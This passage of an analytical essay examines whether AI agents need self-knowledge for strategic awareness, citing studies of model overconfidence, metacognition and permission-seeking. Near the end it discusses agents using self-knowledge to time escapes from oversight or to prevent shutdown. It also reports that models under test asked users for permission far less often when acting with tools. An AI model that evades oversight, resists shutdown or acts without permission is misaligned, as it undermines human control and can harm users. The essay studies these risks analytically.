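AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, counting ties as half, so guessing gives 0.5. All three models badly overestimated their chances of success, and their estimates barely distinguished successes from failures. The estimates seemed slightly worse after the models saw the solution, perhaps because a plausible-looking program raised their estimates, though these differences could be due to chance.

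The estimating agents could read code but not run it, whereas a programmer checking her work would test it. The experiment therefore probably understates what an agent with its usual tools can find out about its own work.

Models also seem to know more about language models in general than about themselves. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 models whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks. On factual questions, the models largely agreed about which were hard and differed mainly in how readily they said yes. When one model was confident about a question and another was not, the difference barely predicted which would do better, after the researchers accounted for overall ability.

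*The Self-Execution Benchmark* (Ezra, Weizman and Azaria, 2025) tested whether models could predict features of their own responses, such as whether they would find a question difficult or refuse to answer it. The models generally did poorly, and larger or more capable ones were not consistently better.

This argument is much better than the one from human skill because it shows competence without self-knowledge in AI agents themselves. It still doesn't establish the conclusion, since an agent that misjudges its chances of fixing a bug can know that its operators can turn it off.

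Agents' lack of self-knowledge may also be easy to reduce. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) reports that models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with their accuracy before fine-tuning, and that fine-tuning for this purpose substantially improved the match in all ten models tested. Developers have a commercial reason to train models this way, because customers want to know when they can rely on an agent.

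### Objections and replies

Someone who still finds the human evidence persuasive could argue that a golfer knows the score only because she is a person with a life outside golf, and that an AI system trained in a single skill might have only that skill.

That describes AlphaGo well, but not an agent built on a language model. Developers train such a model on text about computers, companies and human plans before they train it for any job. Claude Sonnet 4.5 internally represented a scenario as a test before it had written anything. Carlsmith points out that even if developers filtered the text, a sophisticated system might infer strategically important facts from others that nobody thought to remove.

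An agent may also have knowledge that it does not report. Human skill is evidence for this, because the nervous system seems to use forward models that people cannot describe. Moran and Whiting found something similar in the text that language models wrote while deciding whether they could answer a question. On three of the six benchmarks, a simple statistical model that used surface features of this text predicted success better than the language model's own yes or no, so the language model had produced relevant information and then failed to use it.

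Carlsmith's definition of strategic awareness requires an agent to plan with a suitable model of the world, or to behave as if it did, closely enough that the difference doesn't affect predictions. The definition does not mention reporting.

It is fair to reply that forward models are narrow while strategic awareness is broad, but an agent may not need broad awareness to start acquiring resources. Carlsmith describes an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of simple agents to play hide-and-seek. The agents learned to seize blocks and ramps and lock them in place, although OpenAI rewarded them only for hiding or finding. It is unclear how much they planned. So an agent that cannot answer Carlsmith's two questions might still have learned to take whatever helps it.

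An agent can also know something without attending to it. A golfer may think only of the ball during a stroke, then remember at the next tee that she is one shot ahead and choose a safer club. Similarly, an AI agent that works for days has to stop and plan many times, and it can use what it knows about its situation each time. This point may not apply to AI systems that only react to the latest input.

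Learning is a harder case for both sides. To repair a faulty technique, people have to monitor it or have someone else monitor it for them, as Bicknell did when she coached Christensen. A developer can do this for an agent by testing it on thousands of tasks, finding where it fails and retraining it. The agent could then keep improving while knowing nothing about its faults. This supports the fourth step of the argument and extends it from finished skills to skills still being learned.

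But a developer who retrains an agent between jobs cannot warn it partway through a long job that its current approach is failing. Kaddour and colleagues also asked agents for confidence estimates during their work. Confidence fell over time on 71% of tasks with GPT-5.2-Codex and on 97% with Claude Opus 4.5, but it fell by about the same amount whether the agent went on to succeed or fail, so the drop would not help an agent decide when to start again. These agents seem to need better self-monitoring, or someone to watch them while they work.

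Human skill may also be a poor guide to AI agents because people have so little attention to spare. A golfer has to watch her own wrists as she swings, but a developer can have one copy of a model check another's work after it is finished, when checking cannot disrupt it. When Kaddour and colleagues told the checking agent to look for bugs, its overconfidence fell by up to 15 percentage points. The check cost about $0.52 per task instead of $0.23.

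A defender could reply that a single model also has limited capacity, and that Cognition's agent rushed its work when it misjudged how much context it had left. So a developer might prefer an agent that doesn't monitor itself, and have a separate system monitor it instead.

An AI agent could lack self-knowledge even if the larger system it belongs to has it. Carlsmith imagines a company replacing its chief executive with several AI systems. One proposes plans, another predicts how much each plan would earn, a third predicts whether human judges would find it legal and ethical, and a fourth divides it into tasks. Together they form a strategically aware planner, although none of them needs to be one individually.

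Finally, putting is narrow and repetitive, whereas an agent has to plan in settings it has never seen. Carlsmith thinks planning with a model of the world is especially useful in complex and unfamiliar settings that allow little trial and error. Bicknell's experience seems to fit this, since she thought about her bike's brakes only while they were new to her.

Developers could respond by keeping each agent's work narrow. A system that excels at one kind of medical research does not also need to be good at hacking or military strategy. Carlsmith sees real advantages in specialisation, but notes that specialised systems adapt less well when the task changes, and that coordinating several can be harder than using one general system. How much future agents know about their situation will therefore depend partly on what developers build and what customers buy.

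### What an agent gains by knowing its abilities

Self-knowledge can be useful to an agent even if it doesn't know the mechanisms behind its abilities. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are type A, which it completes 90% of the time, and half are type B, which it completes 30% of the time. A success is worth 1 point and a failure 0. The agent can also ask a person for help, which always works but deducts 0.4 points.

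| What the agent does | Average value per task |
|---|---|
| Always tries | 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.60 |
| Always asks | 1 − 0.4 = 0.60 |
| Tries type A and asks for help with type B | 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.75 |

The agent earns a quarter more when it knows which type of task it is good at. It could learn this from a record of its results, without knowing why it is good at type A or how it completes those tasks. If it looked up ten past attempts at each type, and from then on tried only types with more than six successes, it would make the right choice about each type roughly 99 times in 100. A developer could also tell the agent which type it is good at.

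The agent's estimates don't have to be exact, but they have to fall on the right side of 0.6, the value of asking for help. Suppose the agent thinks it will complete 95% of type A and 65% of type B. It knows which type is harder, but because both estimates are above 0.6, it tries everything and earns only 0.60. An agent that gives every task a 60% chance of success is right on average but does no better, because it can't tell the types apart. To decide well, an agent has to tell tasks apart and know roughly how likely it is to succeed at each.

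In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) describe an experiment much like this. They offered models a series of nine contracts for programming tasks. A model that accepted a contract earned $1 if it succeeded and lost $1 if it failed. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model could do half of them. Accepting or declining every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while a model that perfectly predicted its own success would earn $0.50 per contract offered.

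All the models overestimated their chances, even after seeing themselves fail, but their choices were roughly rational given their estimates. GPT-4.1 stayed very overconfident and earned about nothing. Experience mainly made Claude Sonnet 3.5 more cautious. By the fifth contract it was accepting only about half the time, and its profit grew, although it got no better at telling which tasks it could do. Accepting half the contracts at random would have earned nothing, so its profit must have come from some ability it already had to tell these tasks apart.

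The researchers switched off reasoning in this experiment because otherwise a model might have solved the task before estimating its chances. The results may not apply to agents that reason before accepting work. But in a separate experiment with longer tasks, models that reasoned were no better at predicting their success than models that didn't.

Self-knowledge that makes an agent more useful could also make it more dangerous if its objectives were bad. Barkan and colleagues point out that an agent that tries to escape oversight risks detection if it fails, so knowing its abilities would help it choose when to try. Current agents' overconfidence should therefore make such attempts less effective, though not necessarily rarer, since an agent that overrates its chances might try more often. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey of research on models' self-knowledge, also lists undermining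 oversight as a possible risk of better self-monitoring.

### Decisions in a software project

Real projects require several kinds of self-knowledge. Suppose an agent spends four days moving an online shop's customer records to a new database.

| Decision | What the agent has to know | Kind of self-knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| How to write a routine query | How to write it | None that it has to report |
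| Whether its last change caused a test to fail | What it changed and what should have happened | Detecting its own errors |
| Whether to write the conversion program itself or ask a specialist | How often it succeeds at such programs | Its abilities |
| When to promise that the work will be finished | How fast it works and how often it has to redo things | Its abilities |
| Whether to start the next stage in the same session | How much room it has left and how much the stage will take | Its situation and abilities |
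| Whether to delete the old records | What the shop has permitted and whether anyone could restore them | Its situation |
| Whether to rent a larger server | What more computing power would do for the job | Its situation |
| What to save before the nightly shutdown | What will stop when someone switches it off | Its situation |
| What to tell a reviewer who asks how it found a bug | What actually led it to the bug | The steps of its performance |

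Only the last decision needs the kind of knowledge that skilled typists and fielders lack. The agent could finish the job without that knowledge, and the reviewer could check the repair by running the program. Without a true account, she might miss a bad habit that this bug did not expose. But if the agent misjudged its abilities or its situation, it could miss the deadline or destroy the shop's records.

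The decisions about the server and the nightly shutdown are small versions of Carlsmith's two test questions. To do this ordinary job well, an agent needs to know what more computing power would do and what happens when someone turns the agent off. Saving its work before a shutdown is very different from trying to prevent one, and whether an agent would try to prevent one also depends on its objectives. But an agent that can plan for a shutdown already has some of the knowledge it would need to prevent it. It would probably be hard to build a good project agent that could never learn the rest of that knowledge.

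Whether an agent should delete records depends on whether it has permission, which it can lack even when it knows exactly how to delete them. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested whether ten models could tell when to act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to clean up generated files. That request can reasonably be taken as permission to move a file to the bin, but not to delete it permanently.

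Every model stopped to ask the user less often when carrying out tasks with tools than when judging a proposed action. In one model, the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. These models seemed to report knowledge that they then failed to use, which is the reverse of a typist using knowledge she cannot report. Part of the drop may have occurred because the models did not see the proposed action when they carried out the task, and could have chosen one that needed no permission.

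Three of the models also faced cases where a written policy settled what to do, and they followed it almost perfectly. The shop could therefore forbid the agent to delete any record without approval, and the agent would need less judgment about its situation. But such a rule helps only in cases that someone foresaw. If the agent finds on the third day that the new database is full and that overwriting a backup nobody had mentioned would make room, it has to work out for itself whether the rule applies.
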